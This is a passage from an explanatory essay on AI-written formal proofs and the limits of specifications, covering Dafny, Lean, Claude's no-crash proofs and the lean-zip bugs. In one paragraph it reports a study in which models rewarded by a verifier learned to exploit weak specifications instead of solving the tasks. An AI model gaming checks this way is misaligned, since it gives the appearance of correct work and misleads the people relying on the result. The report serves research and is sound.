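  ensures forall x :: x in s ==> x <= m
```

The `requires` line limits the method to lists with at least one number. The `ensures` line is the condition that no number in the list is larger than the result. Dafny turns the program and these conditions into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver. The programmer may have to supply a *loop invariant*, a fact that stays true each time the loop repeats. Here the invariant could be that m is at least as large as every number read so far.

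This specification is too weak because the earlier program that starts from 0 satisfies it, even though it returns 0 for the list −3, −1. Adding `ensures m in s`, which requires the result to come from the list, rules this program out. With no `ensures` line, a program could return any number and still pass. If the `requires` line were impossible to satisfy, every program would pass, because no input would be permitted and so none could make it fail.

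Verus adds similar conditions to programs in Rust, a widely used programming language. In Lean, the specification is usually a separate theorem about the finished function:

```lean
theorem largest_correct (s : List Int) (h : s ≠ []) :
    largest s ∈ s ∧ ∀ x ∈ s, x ≤ largest s
```

A person or model then writes a proof for the kernel to check. Dafny and Verus leave more of this work to the solver, which users must also trust.

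In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained open models to write Dafny programs and rewarded them when the verifier accepted the result. The reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models had learned to exploit gaps in the specifications without solving the intended tasks. This was verifier hacking, although the verifier made no mistake. Tan then removed vulnerable tasks and let the models revise their attempts. On the cleaned benchmark, the pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. The two sets of tasks differ, so the gap between 58.1% and 31.1% doesn't show exactly how much of the first result came from exploiting weak specifications.

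When given the specification, current models do well on standard tasks. Yao measured a 95.0% success rate for GPT-5.4 on 423 Lean specifications. Results are weaker on harder tasks. On VERINA, another Lean benchmark, Tan's system of splitting tasks and repairing proofs solved 7 of 42 previously unsolved tasks. Early results were weak on Dalek-Bench, which uses a real cryptographic library. These figures measure how often a model can satisfy a specification, so a high score doesn't show whether the specifications are good.

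### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

One way to obtain specifications for existing software is to reuse its tests. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem that did this for 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project. Fuzz tests are small programs that feed a library many automatically generated inputs and check for crashes.

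The proofs cover 239 of these test programs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs guarantee each compiled program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion (a check written into the program). The guarantee holds in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

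According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude wrote about 180 million lines of Rocq, or around 600,000 for a program with 18,000 machine instructions. It also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

A proof about every input under 64 MB is far stronger than any number of test runs, but it rules out only crashes and failed assertions. A library could still return a wrong answer if no assertion checks it. The proof also doesn't cover functions that the test programs never call.

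Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, points out that proving properties of compiled code removes the need to trust the compiler or to model each programming language. People must still trust the models of the processor and of Linux. Keles wants developers to name the properties they proved instead of describing whole systems as "formally verified".

Claude proved a more demanding property for the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a common compression format. OpenNET reports that the proof shows the code follows RFC 1950, the format's published standard. The standard existed long before the proof, so Claude could not choose an easier target. But the standard is in English, so somebody still has to check its translation into Rocq.

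### The bugs in lean-zip

The lean-zip library, another version of zlib, shows how a proof can hold while the software around it fails. Ten AI agents built this compression library in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original data, for any data smaller than 1 GB. On its own, this theorem is a weak specification, since a program that left the data unchanged when compressing and decompressing would satisfy it. Other proofs in lean-zip cover parts of the compression method.

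kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the library. The author removed the theorems and documentation, so that nothing would suggest that the code was already verified, and set a Claude agent to attack it. Over about 19 hours, the agent ran more than 105 million tests. It found no memory errors in the code that the proofs covered, but it did find two bugs outside that code.

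One was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, about which nobody had proved any theorems. That part used the file size given in an archive's header without checking it. If the header of a 156-byte file gave a size of several exabytes, lean-zip would try to allocate that much memory and crash.

The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime, the software that runs compiled Lean programs. To store an array of n bytes, the runtime allocated 24 + n bytes of memory. When n was close to the largest 64-bit number, this sum wrapped around to about 23, so the runtime allocated too little memory and could write data past the end of it. The bug affected any Lean program that allocated such an array, not only lean-zip. The proofs could not reveal it because they assumed that the runtime worked correctly.

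The tests are good evidence that proofs prevent bugs in the code they cover, but they also show why users need to know what the proofs do not cover. Gunton describes a similar problem with SP1 Hypercube, a system for producing cryptographic proofs that a program ran correctly. Its developers announced that they would verify the correctness of all its core components in Lean. The work established strong security properties for certain parts, but a later review found gaps beyond the known limits. Symbolic Software (2026) reported five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company that sells verified code. The report is one side of a bitter dispute in which Cryspen accused Symbolic Software of acting in bad faith.

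### Whether the hard judgement has only moved

Critics conclude that, now that proofs are easier to produce, the difficult work has moved to specifications. Tolmach and Klaus argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that AI-written proofs are very good at finding bugs but do not settle whether a program is correct, because someone still has to choose the right model and assumptions. Their company sells verification services and so benefits from this view, but the lean-zip bugs support their argument.

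Supporters of proof checking reply that a statement is usually far shorter than its proof and that people can fix it before the search begins. A few experts can then check the statement, while machines check the millions of lines of proof that nobody could read. The best example is the Riemann hypothesis, which has a short statement that experts had vetted before Claude found the proof.

Kallel and El Louadi tested the claim about length on OpenAI's ten results from August. The proofs take up 20.6 MB and the statements 55.6 KB, a ratio of 379 to 1. However, the statements introduce 218 definitions of their own, often for ideas that already have a standard meaning. The statement for the disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture is only 223 lines long but has 22 local definitions, and checking them requires an expert on operator algebras who also reads Lean. The project's records attribute the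 review to AI agents, though a person may also have read the statements.

They argue more broadly that machine checking removes a check that used to happen as part of reading the proof. A mathematician who reads a proof line by line has to understand the objects involved, and is likely to notice if the theorem is about the wrong ones. Once a machine checks the proof, someone has to examine the statement as a separate task. If specialists in a field can spare 200 hours a year and each statement takes 20 hours to examine, they can examine ten. An AI system that produces 100 theorems a year would leave 90 unexamined, and more if proofs became easier to produce.

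They also argue that no program can take over the task completely. To compare a formal statement with an informal question, a program needs a formal version of the question. Someone then has to judge whether that version is right, which is the original problem again. This argument convincingly rules out certainty, but useful evidence is still possible. Höhn's theorems about the simple groups can expose a bad definition, and a proof that a local definition is equivalent to Mathlib's removes the need to judge it separately.

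Kallel and El Louadi's main example is also weaker than they suggest. A critic claimed that the groups in OpenAI's Connes result fail a condition of the conjecture, and the public argument was still unresolved four weeks later. But Kallel and El Louadi report that the formal statement includes this condition and defines it in the standard way, so Lean has checked that the groups satisfy it. The dispute over this condition continued because people did not use the available proof, though an expert still needs to check the other definitions.

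The expert time a statement needs matters more than its length relative to the proof. The simple-groups proof is about 7,700 times as long as the definitions in its statement, but Buzzard knew of nobody who had carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. Tan notes that an expert team took a month to translate just the statement of the key theorem in the Liquid Tensor Experiment, an earlier formalization of research mathematics.

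Setting the statement in advance prevents the generator from replacing it with an easier one, but it cannot correct a mistake already in it. Erdős problem 124 had a fixed statement that was wrong. A version of the statement written independently by a person can help reveal such mistakes. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) stated the classification of finite simple groups in Lean seven years before Axiom proved it. It used an axiom that proves anything in place of the proofs its definitions needed. If someone removed that axiom and proved that Axiom's theorem implies the older statement, an error would remain only if it were in both versions or in something they share.

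AI developers don't always separate writing a theorem statement from proving it. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, the same models wrote the theorem statements, the key definitions and the proofs, under human supervision. An error in interpreting the paper being formalized can then appear in all three.

Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a safer method for translating programs from Rocq to Lean. A tool automatically derives the specification from the original program, and the model must prove that its translation satisfies that specification. One person can therefore check the tool instead of a separate specification for every program. But the method needs an existing program to translate, and a faithful translation preserves that program's mistakes.

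The shortage of qualified readers may ease faster than Kallel and El Louadi expect. They assume the supply is fixed for several years, but Taylor needed only about ten hours of classes to learn to check formal versions of papers. Good libraries also reduce the work, because experts can check a definition once and many later theorems can use it, though a mistake in the definition would affect all of those theorems. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support a large, coordinated effort, but warn that formalizing everything as quickly as possible would probably do lasting damage if done badly. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-written formalizations, carries a notice that Lean has checked the proofs but that people still need to verify whether the statements match the original papers.
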